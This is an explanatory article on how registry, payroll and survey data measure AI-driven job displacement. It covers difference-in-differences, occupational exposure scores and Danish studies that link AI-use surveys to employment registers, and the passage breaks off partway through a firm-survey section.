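# Registry data versus survey data in measuring AI-driven job displacement

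## What does it mean for AI to displace a job, and how could data show it?

AI-driven job displacement is a fall in employers' demand for workers because AI does tasks that those workers used to do. Economists began studying it much more after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text and computer code, in November 2022. Their evidence comes from four kinds of data: government registers (whole-population databases built from tax or social insurance records), records from payroll-processing companies, surveys, and other private data such as job advertisements and company spending.

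The results are hard to compare. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used US pay records through June 2026 and found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to national registers and ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings and hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

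The two percentages differ partly because the studies cover different countries, age groups and end dates, but probably more because the two teams compared different things. The American team sorted occupations by exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with, whether or not anybody in it uses AI. The Danish team sorted people and workplaces by adoption, meaning actual use. Neither percentage measures the number of jobs lost to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues present theirs as descriptive and make no claim about cause.

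### Where displacement can appear

Most people picture job displacement as layoffs, but layoffs caused by AI are hard to count. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports a tally by the bank Goldman Sachs of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about 1,200 of them in the last month. The tally relies on the reasons companies give, which may be wrong. Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal, in *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), suspect that some of these employers were freeing up cash to invest in AI, or cutting staff they had over-hired during the pandemic. The tally can also miss layoffs, because employers who replace people with software don't have to announce it.

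Employers can also shrink without laying anyone off, because of a piece of arithmetic that holds for any firm, occupation or country:

change in employment = hires − separations

A separation is any end of a job, whether by quitting, layoff or retirement. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff and 200 separations a year, all from quitting and retirement, and normally hires 200 replacements. If it decides that AI can cover some of the work and hires only 150, it ends the year with 950 people and no layoffs. The 50 applicants it would otherwise have hired never appear in its records. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, point out that firms may well cut hiring before they cut existing staff, so people looking for a first job would be affected first. In the US payroll records, too, the gap for young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring.

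A fall in hiring does not necessarily mean a fall in employment. When jobs are scarce, people tend to quit less, and fewer separations can offset fewer hires. A study that measures only hires or only separations can therefore mislead.

Jobs that nobody filled are harder to count than layoffs, because someone has to estimate how many there should have been. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes an estimate from the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued along its 2005–2019 path. Recorded white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Unlike that recorded fall, the 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The researchers name higher interest rates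 and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as other possible causes.

Lower pay and shorter hours do not change the headcount. An employer who needs less of a translator's time might keep the translator on for three days a week, or skip a pay rise. In theory, pay could move in either direction. Humlum and Vestergaard note that a worker who becomes more productive with a chatbot might earn more, might lose higher-value tasks to it, or might accept unchanged pay because the tool makes the job more pleasant.

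Last, tasks can change while the job, hours and pay stay the same. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some teachers reported the new task of detecting homework written by AI. Employers there may need less human labour for the old tasks, which is displacement in the sense used here, but employment figures don't change because the workers have moved to other tasks.

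AI can also raise demand for labour, which complicates every outcome above. Suppose AI halves the hours needed to translate a page, and the price halves with it. If customers then order three times as many pages, the translation agency needs 50% more hours of work. If they order only 20% more, it needs 40% fewer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make the general point that higher productivity can raise or lower employment, depending on how strongly demand for the product responds. Employment data contain only the net result, so flat employment could mean either no displacement or a good deal of displacement offset by new demand.

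### Four kinds of data

| Kind of data | Coverage | Contents | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government registers | Denmark: every employee's job. United States: employees whose employers file wage reports with the states | Denmark: occupation, age, hours and pay, monthly. United States: age, pay and industry, quarterly; no occupation and usually no hours | Absent |
| Payroll-company data | Employees of the firms that buy the service | Occupation (from job titles), age, pay, full-time status | Absent |
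| Surveys | A sample of households or firms | Households: occupation, age, hours, self-reported pay. Firms: headcount and pay by industry or occupation, without age | Present in some, as the answer to a direct question |
| Private traces | Jobs advertised online, people who post résumés, customers of one company | Advertisements: occupation, often a pay range. Résumés: job history. Spending records: sums paid to AI suppliers | Only by inference, from spending or from skills named in advertisements |

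The entries on US federal sources follow Beech (2026), *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, which inventories what those sources contain and concludes that they cannot yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the labour market. US wage records track individual workers across employers for years, on a scale no household survey matches, but they record a worker's industry and not their occupation. In these records, a programmer and a receptionist at the same software firm differ only in pay. Most US sources also lack hours, so a drop in someone's earnings could mean a lower hourly rate or a shorter week. The wage records also exclude independent contractors, such as freelance illustrators.

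The last column of the table causes the most trouble. The sources that record jobs best contain nothing about AI, and those that cover AI rarely include what happened to the workers afterwards. The US Census Bureau, for instance, asks a sample of firms every two weeks whether they use AI and also holds the linked wage records, but according to Beech, it has not connected the two.

Researchers have two ways around this. The more common is to keep the job data and use an exposure score in place of adoption, but the score does not show whether people in a high-scoring occupation use AI at all. The other is to survey people about their AI use and then look up the same people in a register. This is possible in Denmark because its registers identify everyone by a personal number. In a summary of the Danish study, RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard argue for combining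 surveys with registers. They reason that registers alone miss changes inside the workplace, while surveys alone may overstate AI's reach, since the time workers say they save often does not change their pay or employment.

### Comparing two groups over time

No data can show the labour market as it would have been without AI. The standard substitute is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change over time in a comparison group from the change in the affected group.

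In an invented example, a region has 1,000 young workers in exposed occupations and 2,000 in less exposed ones in November 2022. Three years later it has 950 and 2,100. The exposed group has shrunk by 5% and the other has grown by 5%, so the difference-in-differences estimate is −10 percentage points. If the exposed group had also grown by 5%, it would have reached 1,050, so 950 is a shortfall of about 9.5%. The 19% in the US payroll study is a shortfall of this kind. In the example, the shortfall is 100 jobs, of which 50 disappeared and 50 were never created.

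Reading the −10 as the effect of AI assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without it. Researchers cannot test that assumption directly, but they can check for a pre-trend, meaning a gap that was already opening or closing before the event. If the exposed group had been falling behind by 2 points a year since 2019, continuation of that trend would account for 6 of the 10 points. Subtracting the trend, as Humlum and Vestergaard do in some of their estimates, leaves 4. This assumes the trend would have continued, and trends that start in a pandemic often don't. A steady gap before the event makes the original assumption more plausible, but some other shock could still have hit the same occupations at about the same time as AI.

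The comparison group can cause errors too. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, note that displaced workers who move into less exposed occupations enlarge the measured gap. Suppose 30 of the 2,100 in the invented region moved from exposed jobs. The method counts each of them twice, as a loss in the exposed group and a gain in the less exposed one. Without these moves, the less exposed group would have grown by 3.5%, and the estimate would be −8.5.

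A different problem arises when AI reduces employment everywhere. If the change in employment were 3 percentage points lower in both groups, the region would end with 920 exposed workers and 2,040 others, 90 fewer jobs than in the first version. The estimate would still be −10, because −8 minus +2 is the same as −5 minus +5. It leaves out the effect common to both groups, which economists call the missing intercept.

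Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that a Danish firm without chatbots could still lose staff to a rival that has them, or could freeze hiring merely because it expects AI to arrive. They give several reasons to think that a comparison of adopters with non-adopters misses little. In a model of the labour market with plausible demand responses, adopters affect non-adopters only if the adopters' own employment or pay changes, and the study found no such change. The exposed occupations' share of all Danish hours and earnings also stayed at about 20%, and 99.5% of non-adopters said that chatbots had not affected their pay. This is a reasonable case that spillovers between firms are small, but a weaker case that hiring freezes are. A freeze does not pass through adopters and could occur in both groups at once, and the broader it is, the more of it a comparison between them will miss. The steady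 share is evidence against a freeze only if the freeze was confined to exposed occupations.

The estimate also depends on chance. A different sample of workers would have given a somewhat different result, so researchers report a confidence interval around the estimate. If they repeated the sampling many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. Loosely, the interval is the range of effects compatible with the data. If the invented estimate of −10 has a standard error of 4, the 95% interval runs from about −18 to −2.

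Intervals matter most when the estimate is near zero. Suppose two studies both estimate no change, one with an interval from −2 to +2 and the other from −12 to +12. Newspapers could report both as finding no effect, but only the first is evidence against a 10-point fall. The Danish claim to rule out effects above 2% is likewise based on the edges of a narrow interval.

Meng and Chen calculate how much generative AI could have reduced employment at current levels of use. Employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their work hours using it from late 2024 to mid-2026, and they reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Even if employers had cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, employment would have fallen by only around 2%. Meng and Chen re-estimated two comparisons from the Current Population Survey, the monthly US household survey, and both were too imprecise to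 rule out that extreme case. The calculation depends on an assumption about how AI hours are spread across occupations, and Meng and Chen made several choices after seeing results, so its exact bounds are less reliable than its general conclusion.

### Why November 2022, and why it is a rough date

Difference-in-differences needs a date separating before from after, and most studies use ChatGPT's release. Humlum and Vestergaard give the usual reasons for this choice. Public awareness of chatbots jumped that month, most workers who adopted ChatGPT did so within a year, and a shared date makes studies easier to compare.

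But widespread use at work came later than the release, because the models of 2022 were weak and people take up such tools gradually. The Danish survey did not ask exactly when each person began. Fairlie and Wu find no consensus on when AI use became widespread, and they suggest that 2026 may be the first year with enough AI use at work to detect effects on new graduates. If that is right, an average that starts in November 2022 understates the effect. An employment loss of 6 points that began in January 2024 would appear as 3 points in an average over 2023 and 2024. Month-by-month estimates, which Humlum and Vestergaard also report, avoid this problem but are less precise.

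Other economic changes also make AI's effect hard to isolate. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and the economists at SIEPR cite two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall between those two dates. Employers had also hired heavily during the pandemic, so 2022 may be an unusually high baseline. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added their broadest set of controls in a February 2026 update, the decline among young workers was not statistically significant until 2024. The notes to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates their payroll figures monthly, attribute the earlier declines mostly to factors other than AI.

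A later starting date would also change how to interpret the Danish result. Its data end in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release but perhaps only one year after AI could have made much difference to hiring.

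## How are occupations scored for exposure to AI, and what do the scores assume?

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced the exposure score that economists cite most. The team, most of whom worked at OpenAI, estimated how much US work could be sped up by large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They did not try to separate tasks that AI would take over from tasks that it would help people do.

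### The Eloundou score, step by step

The score starts from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what people in each occupation do. The version that Eloundou and colleagues used lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. For example, acute care nurses set up and monitor equipment such as ventilators, and online merchants e-mail customers to confirm their purchases.

Raters then gave each task a label, depending on whether AI could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality:

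- E0 (no exposure): an LLM would not halve the time, or would make the result worse.
- E1 (direct exposure): an LLM could halve the time on its own, through an interface like ChatGPT.
- E2 (exposure through software): an LLM could not do it alone, but software built on top of one could.

Quality counts as unchanged if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. The raters had to imagine a worker of average expertise with a laptop and the best OpenAI model of the time. They were to assume that the model could handle about 2,000 words of context and had no information about the past year's events. Translating a text is E1 under these rules. Booking a restaurant table is E2, because somebody would have to connect the LLM to a booking service. Repairing faulty products is E0, because it requires physical work.

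The researchers turned the labels into three scores for each occupation:

α = share of tasks labelled E1

β = share of E1 + 0.5 × share of E2

ζ = share of E1 + share of E2

Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, of which 6 are E1, 8 are E2 and 6 are E0. Then α is 6/20 = 0.3, β is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, and ζ is 0.7. Most studies use β. The weight of one half reflects the extra investment that E2 tasks require, but nobody measured it.

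Two occupations can have the same β for different reasons. An occupation with 10 E1 tasks and 10 E0 tasks scores 0.5 because a chatbot could already speed up half of its tasks. An occupation with 20 E2 tasks also scores 0.5, although none of them would get faster until somebody builds the software.

Both people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, labelled the tasks. They chose the same label 65.6% of the time. They agreed on whether a task was E1 80.8% of the time, but people gave that label to about 15% of tasks and GPT-4 to about 14%, so raters who assigned it at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time. Some of the disagreements cancel out when averaged over an occupation's tasks, and the two sets of occupation scores are fairly similar. However, GPT-4's β was highest for mathematicians, at 100%, while the human raters' was highest for survey researchers, at 84%.

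### From a score to a pay record

O\*NET identifies occupations by eight-digit codes, which job records rarely use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used payroll data from the company ADP, had to shorten the codes to six digits and convert them from the 2018 edition of the US occupational classification to the 2010 edition, which ADP uses to code workers' job titles. Titles are missing for roughly 30% of the sample, and the researchers filled the gaps where they could from the same worker's records in other months.

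Each conversion between occupation codes makes the scores less precise. If an old code covers two newer occupations that score 0.7 and 0.3, everyone under the old code might get 0.5. Random errors of this kind usually make exposed and unexposed groups look more alike than they are, so they are more likely to hide a gap between the groups than to create one.

The researchers then ranked the occupations and divided them into five groups, or quintiles, from least to most exposed. This reduces the dependence on exact scores, but the quintiles show only relative exposure. If a better model doubled every occupation's score, the quintiles would stay the same. The exposed group can also be large, since the top two quintiles held about 57% of the 22-to-25-year-olds in the ADP sample in November 2022.

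Studies of other countries often use the American scores. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) tested this practice in *Global Automation Atlas* by having an LLM rate 18,797 tasks separately for each of 124 countries. The ratings covered all kinds of automation, not only AI. The median rank correlation with the American ordering of occupations was 0.95 in high-income countries and 0.76 in low-income countries (1 would mean an identical order). Using American scores therefore looks fairly safe for Denmark and much less so for poorer countries.

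### Other ways to score an occupation

Economists were scoring occupations before ChatGPT existed. Felten, Raj and Seamans start from abilities instead of tasks. They use ratings from crowd workers to link areas of AI progress, such as image recognition, to the human abilities that O\*NET lists for each occupation. They scored 774 occupations and rescaled the results to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which compares seven such measures. A score of 1 is therefore well above average, but it does not correspond to any share of the job.

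Webb extracted word pairs from the text of AI patents and calculated how often the same pairs appear in each occupation's task descriptions. The scores reflect what inventors were trying to do, which may be quite different from what employers can buy.

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock rated work activities for their suitability for machine learning, the technique of training software on examples. Eloundou and colleagues modelled their method on this one. Across the 750 occupations that Eloundou and colleagues compared, the suitability scores range only from 2.60 to 3.55, so a small change in the ratings could move an occupation a long way up or down the ranking.

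Usage-based measures rely on records of what people do with AI rather than judgments about what it could do. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Anthropic's model, Claude, by the O\*NET task they relate to. Researchers at Microsoft derived a similar "applicability" score from conversations with its Copilot chatbot. These measures can change as use changes, but each covers only one company's customers. Some of those customers are not at work, so a law student's question about contracts may count towards the score for lawyers. Coverage can also change between releases. The Anthropic index's March 2025 release included only use of the consumer app, while later ones added traffic from other companies' software.

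These measures often agree. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.954 between the Eloundou scores and those of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. But agreement is weak evidence that the scores are right. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that the ability-based and LLM-based scores are not independent, because both draw on O\*NET.

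Most of the agreement between scores may also reflect only whether the work is physical. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) built an index of how easily AI could learn each task through reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through repeated attempts and feedback. An LLM rated 17,951 tasks on eight criteria, such as whether a computer can simulate the setting and how easily the result can be verified. Tasks that need a body scored zero. Across all occupations, the index had a correlation of 0.912 with β. Without the physical tasks, the correlation was 0.379 with β and −0.102 with the human-rated version of β.

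Both measures rate dishwashers as less exposed than payroll clerks, but they differ much more on which office work is most exposed. In their payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results for young workers with five alternative scores, which suggests that the findings don't depend heavily on the choice of score. This does less to rule out some other shock to office work, because all the scores would pick that up too.

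### Automating and complementary use

The Anthropic index also labels use of Claude as "automative" when the AI substitutes for the person's labour and "augmentative" when it complements that labour, leaving some conversations unclassified. If a manager pastes in a report and asks for a finished summary, that looks like automation. If she asks Claude to criticise her own draft and then revises it herself, that looks like augmentation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now call augmentation "complementary usage", because "labour-augmenting" already has a different technical meaning in growth economics.

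For each occupation, the researchers calculated the share of related conversations in each category. These are shares of conversations, not of work. An occupation could have a high automating share based on very few conversations, so the researchers checked that their results were similar without the low-use occupations. Occupations with high automating shares also tend to have more Claude use overall. Those in the lowest automation group averaged 0.05% of all conversations, against 0.73% in the highest. To separate automating use from total use, the researchers put both into one regression with complementary use. Among workers aged 22 to 25, only automating use was significantly associated with falling employment.

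The split is a closer measure of displacement than β, but it is based only on how people use AI in a chat. A worker who hands over a whole memo may spend the time saved on another memo, so her employer needs her as much as before. And a team whose members use AI only to improve their own drafts may need fewer people to do the same work.

### What the scores assume

The Eloundou score treats an occupation as a fixed list of separate tasks. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis would be largely invalid if such lists do not represent how people work. The lists also miss tasks that AI creates, such as checking for AI-written homework, which Danish teachers reported.

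It also weights all tasks equally, or gives double weight to those that O\*NET calls "core". If only the 8 E2 tasks and 4 of the E0 tasks in the 20-task example are core, β falls from 0.5 to 0.44. A job's most time-consuming task still counts no more than any other core task. When Eloundou and colleagues tried weighting by O\*NET's importance ratings, their main findings barely changed, though they noted that ignoring importance gave some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) instead weights tasks by how important British workers said they were in their own jobs.

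A single score per occupation cannot show which tasks AI can do, and this may matter more than how many it can do. *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (King's College London, 2026) summarises research by Klein Teeselink and Carey on job advertisements in 39 countries. They found that equally exposed occupations could fare quite differently, and that advertisements fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many tasks open to automation, such as data entry.

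Everybody in an occupation gets the same score, whether they are 23 or 55. Yet *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which scores individual job advertisements, finds that senior posts tend to be more exposed than junior ones within the same occupation. If that holds generally, it counts against the simplest explanation of why young workers have done worse, that juniors do the tasks AI can do. That explanation could still be right, because senior workers might use AI for tasks that juniors would have been hired to do.

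The scores also do not forecast demand, so an occupation with a β of 0.8 could grow. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink say that their index does not predict net employment.

Finally, the score assumes the AI of early 2023, and I would expect this to be the assumption that current models strain most.

The rubric's examples of E2 tasks include summarising documents longer than 2,000 words and finding up-to-date facts on the internet. Leading chatbots now do both without extra software, so under the rubric's wording many E2 tasks now count as E1. If all 8 E2 tasks in the example were rescored as E1, β would rise from 0.5 to 0.7. The ranking of occupations would also change, because the occupation with 20 E2 tasks would go from 0.5 to 1 while the one with 10 E1 and 10 E0 tasks would stay at 0.5.

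The halved-time rule has also become less useful as models have improved. A task that takes half as long with AI and a task that AI can finish alone both count as E1. The difference is large for displacement, since at constant output the employer needs half the hours for the first and almost none for the second. As models get better at working unaided, more tasks move from the first group to the second without a change in score.

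Exposure scores vary with the model that rates the tasks, which complicates the obvious remedy of re-rating them with newer models. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the Eloundou rubric and identical tasks to three newer models. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between the models, and their agreement on labels was as low as 57%. In a difference-in-differences study of US counties, the estimated effect went from significantly negative to insignificantly positive depending on which model rated the tasks. If one model had only given higher ratings overall, the size of the estimate would have changed but not its sign, so the models must have disagreed about which work is exposed.

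Some rubrics are more stable. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink had three models apply their rubric, and the resulting occupation scores correlated at 0.965 or higher with those from their main model. Some of that stability presumably comes from the physical tasks, on which the models rarely disagreed.

### Do the scores predict who uses AI?

A score that describes tasks imperfectly could still be useful if it identified where people adopt AI. In *Who Adopts AI?*, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) tested this in Denmark. They linked surveys from 2023 and 2024, in which firms reported the technologies they used, to registers showing each firm's mix of occupations in 2015, well before the recent spread of AI. They calculated each firm's exposure under five scores and checked whether more exposed firms were more likely to have adopted AI than other firms in the same industry and province,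 controlling for characteristics such as size, revenue and the share of blue-collar workers.

The table shows the percentage-point difference in the probability of adoption associated with a score one standard deviation higher. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Score | Main ingredient | Difference in adoption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb (2019) | Patent text | 0.7 | −3.2 to 4.6 |
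| Felten and colleagues (2018) | AI benchmarks and abilities | −2.8 | −6.3 to 0.7 |
| Felten and colleagues (2021) | Newer benchmarks and abilities | 6.9 | −0.5 to 14.3 |
| Eloundou and colleagues (2023) | LLM capabilities and tasks | 3.8 | −1.3 to 8.9 |
| Engberg and colleagues (2024) | Benchmarks tracked year by year | 8.9 | 2.6 to 15.2 |

Only the Engberg score clearly predicts adoption. Pulito and colleagues conclude that scores built on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI performance, do better than those built on patents or LLM capabilities. However, the data do not show that the Engberg score is better than the Eloundou score, because the interval for the Eloundou score reaches 8.9, the Engberg estimate. Three of the four researchers also helped create the Engberg score, so an independent test would be useful.

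More importantly, the outcome is a poor match for the Eloundou score, which was designed for LLMs. Adoption here means using machine learning, natural language processing, machine vision or voice recognition. It excludes generative AI, such as ChatGPT, although about half of the surveyed firms reported using generative AI by 2024. Pulito and colleagues found that firms with more science and engineering graduates tended to adopt the older technologies, while those with more graduates in other fields tended to adopt generative AI. The score might well predict the use of LLMs better than it predicts the use of the older technologies.

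Records of Claude use suggest that exposure scores partly track actual AI use. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.640 between the Eloundou scores and Anthropic's measure of observed exposure across 756 occupations, so the scores account for about 41% of the variation. This probably overstates how well the scores track use, because the observed measure, by Massenkoff and McCrory, seems to use the Eloundou ratings as one of its inputs. When Garg and colleagues added country-specific ratings to fixed scores and measures of national readiness, predictions of firms' AI use improved in 19 of 23 European countries.

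When exposure scores match actual AI use imperfectly, an exposure study can understate AI's effect on the employment of workers who use it. Suppose that 60% of workers in exposed occupations use AI, compared with 30% in less exposed ones, and that employers cut their demand for users by 10%. Employment would then fall by 6% in the exposed occupations and by 3% in the others. The gap between them would be 3 percentage points, less than a third of the 10% effect on users.

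## What do Danish registers show when they are linked to surveys of who uses AI?

All Danish registers use the same personal numbers, so researchers can join records that different agencies collected for different purposes. The main register for studying jobs is the Employment Statistics of Employees (BFL, its Danish initials), which the tax authorities compile and Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, harmonises. Since 2008 it has listed the pay, hours, occupation and industry of every employee's job each month. It also identifies the employer, so researchers can follow a person from one firm to the next, or count the people a firm hired and lost in a given month. Economists call this matched employer–employee data. Other registers add age, gender and wealth.

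Researchers add surveys to the registers to find out who uses AI. Statistics Denmark can invite people from a chosen occupation or workplace through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. It selects them by personal number, so researchers can match every answer to the respondent's job history.

Denmark is also a place where any effect of AI on jobs should appear early. According to ynet's *מפטרת בלי בעיה* (2026), an Israeli news report on a Bloomberg interview, 42% of Danish firms used AI in 2025, against an EU average of 20%. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the Danish central bank, said in the interview that Danish firms can hire and fire easily and that people are used to changing jobs. Firms can therefore adjust their staff quickly, but workers they let go may find other jobs just as quickly, which would keep national employment steady.

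Two teams have linked AI surveys to the monthly register. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers about AI and found no effect on employment. Economists at the central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, used a survey of firms and found a substantial shortfall in employment at those that adopted AI early.

### The survey of workers

Humlum and Vestergaard studied 11 occupations: teachers, journalists, software developers, lawyers and other legal staff, accountants, financial advisers, office clerks, and specialists in IT support, customer support, marketing and human resources. Each occupation needed at least one task with direct exposure (E1) in the Eloundou ratings, a clear set of occupation codes and enough workers to analyse.

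The team randomly selected workplaces within each occupation and invited all the relevant workers there. It sent 115,000 invitations in late 2023 and another 115,000 a year later, and received about 25,000 complete responses each time. The 2024 responses came from about 7,000 workplaces.

That is a response rate of about 22%, which would be a problem if people who like AI were more willing to answer. The team used the registers to check that respondents resembled the wider population in age, gender, experience, earnings and wealth. It also randomly varied the incentives for taking part, to compare reluctant respondents with eager ones, and found that its results did not depend on willingness to answer.

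In the 2024 round, 43% of workers said their employer encouraged chatbot use, 21% said it was allowed and 6% said it was banned. The share of workers who had used a chatbot at work was 41% where employers took no initiative and 93% where they combined encouragement with training and a company chatbot.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters depends on similar employers having made different choices. Within an occupation, firms' size, age, productivity and other recorded characteristics explained only 1.3% of the variation in employers' encouragement of AI use. This makes the comparison more credible, but employers may have differed in ways the registers do not cover, such as their plans for growth.

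### Pay and hours

The core of the analysis is a difference-in-differences equation with a separate estimate for every month:

y(i,t) = a(i) + c(i,t) + β(t) × A(i) + error

Here y(i,t) is the earnings of worker i in month t, and a(i) is that worker's usual earnings. The term c(i,t) is the earnings path expected from the worker's occupation, age, gender and experience. A(i) is 1 for adopters and 0 for non-adopters. The estimate β(t) is the earnings gap between adopters and non-adopters in month t minus the gap in November 2022.

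Adopters whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more than comparable non-adopters, and other adopters earned about 4% more. Both gaps existed before ChatGPT and changed little afterwards. The monthly estimates rule out changes in earnings of more than 3%. The 2% limit comes from yearly averages, adjusted for the adopters' slightly stronger earlier trend.

The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect either, but the confidence intervals for individual occupations are wide.

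The worker-level analysis missed anyone who had already lost a job in one of the 11 occupations, because everyone in the 2024 survey still had such a job in June of that year. To cover this gap, Humlum and Vestergaard used the register to follow everyone who had worked at the surveyed workplaces before chatbots arrived, whether or not they stayed. Hours did not change differently for people from workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Total hours at those workplaces also stayed within 2% of the comparison, and monthly job creation and destruction stayed within 0.5% of employment.

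These limits rule out large effects, but only a small effect was to be expected by 2024. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported that users saved 2.8% of their work hours on average, and that 83% of workers used chatbots where employers encouraged it, compared with 47% elsewhere. If every saved hour had become a cut in staff, this 36-point difference in use would have reduced hours at encouraging workplaces by about 1.0% (36% × 2.8%) relative to others. The workplace result cannot exclude a reduction that small, because its margin is 2%. This calculation is not from the study, and most users said they spent the saved time on other tasks.

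The 2025 version used data through June 2024 and ruled out effects above 1%. It attributed the absence of an effect to modest time savings and to employers passing on only 3–7% of productivity gains as higher pay. The 2026 version added six months of data, changed some of the comparisons and could only rule out effects above 2%. It put more emphasis on new tasks as the explanation.

### People who changed occupation

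One outcome in the register did change. Between November 2022 and December 2024, the hours adopters worked in their latest occupation rose relative to those of non-adopters by about 4% of a full-time job, meaning that adopters were more likely to have recently moved into that occupation. The gap was flat before ChatGPT and grew steadily afterwards.

These moves were most often into IT support and, to some extent, office clerk jobs, where newcomers can often choose their own tools and need no formal licence. There was no such effect among teachers and accountants, who need years of prior education. The earnings of adopters who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, and these adopters tended to move into better-paid occupations where chatbots were more relevant.

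Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may help people enter new fields by supplying expertise they lack. They acknowledge that the link could also run the other way, since someone who has just started in IT support may find a chatbot more useful than a colleague with ten years' experience would. The 12-point figure does not show which way the link runs, because people often change occupation for better pay, and the comparison group is all other employed workers, most of whom did not switch.

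The switching result also shows a drawback of subtracting trends. In the yearly averages, the estimate for all adopters is only 1.3%, well below the 4% gap at the end of the period. The method fits a straight line to the adopters' path over all the years, so it treats part of a steadily growing effect as a trend and subtracts it. This could also hide a slowly growing effect on pay. The monthly estimates avoid this problem, so their 3% limit is safer to quote for earnings.

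### The fall in early-career jobs

Denmark has seen a decline in early-career employment similar to the one in US payroll records, in several AI-exposed occupations including software development, customer support, legal work and marketing. Early-career workers held about 8% of jobs across the 11 occupations studied in October 2022, and their share had fallen by about 0.6 percentage points by December 2024.

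Humlum and Vestergaard could check whether the fall happened at the workplaces that had adopted AI. It did not. The early-career share changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and the confidence interval excluded a difference of more than about a third of a percentage point. They then worked out the largest contribution that adoption could have made:

0.43 (share of workplaces that encourage chatbots) × 0.33 (largest fall compatible with the data) ≈ 0.14 percentage points

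That is less than a quarter of the 0.6-point fall. They suggest that wider economic changes, or hiring freezes in anticipation of AI, may explain the rest.

The calculation assumes that AI had no effect at the other 57% of workplaces, although nearly half of the workers there used chatbots. If the effect on young workers were instead proportional to the share of people who used AI, a 36-point difference in use would correspond to a fall of at most 0.33 points. Average use across all workplaces was about 62%, which would correspond to a fall of up to 0.57 points, nearly the whole decline.

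This alternative is an extreme case, not an estimate. It uses the edge of the interval, although the best estimate was about zero, and it counts someone who has tried a chatbot once the same as a daily user. The 2025 version also directly compared workplaces with high and low chatbot use and found no difference in total employment. Still, the 0.14 figure is an upper limit only on what employers' encouragement could explain, not on what AI could explain.

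### The survey of firms

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses Statistics Denmark's official survey of firms' IT use, which follows a common EU format. The EU's statistics office dropped the questions about AI in 2022, but Statistics Denmark kept them, so the researchers could identify firms that first reported using AI in 2023. This was impossible in countries without 2022 data.

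The early date matters to their argument because employment adjusts slowly, so only firms that adopted AI some time ago have had time to respond. By 2025, in their view, AI was so common that the remaining non-users no longer made a credible comparison group. The share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, mostly for generating text and code. It has since risen to 59%, according to the central bank's page for its podcast *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (Nationalbanken, 2026), which discusses a companion analysis.

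Adopters differed from other firms from the start. They were larger and employed more people in exposed occupations. The team therefore compared each firm with its own past, in three steps:

1. Estimate the path that each firm's employment was following in 2021 and 2022.
2. Measure how far the firm's later employment departs from that path.
3. Compare the departures of 2023 adopters with those of firms that reported no AI use, in the same detailed industry and month.

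A hypothetical firm illustrates the result. It had the equivalent of 46 full-time staff in January 2021 and 50 in January 2023, an increase of two a year. At that rate, it would have reached 56 by January 2026. If it still had 50 then, it would be 11% below trend without having cut any posts.

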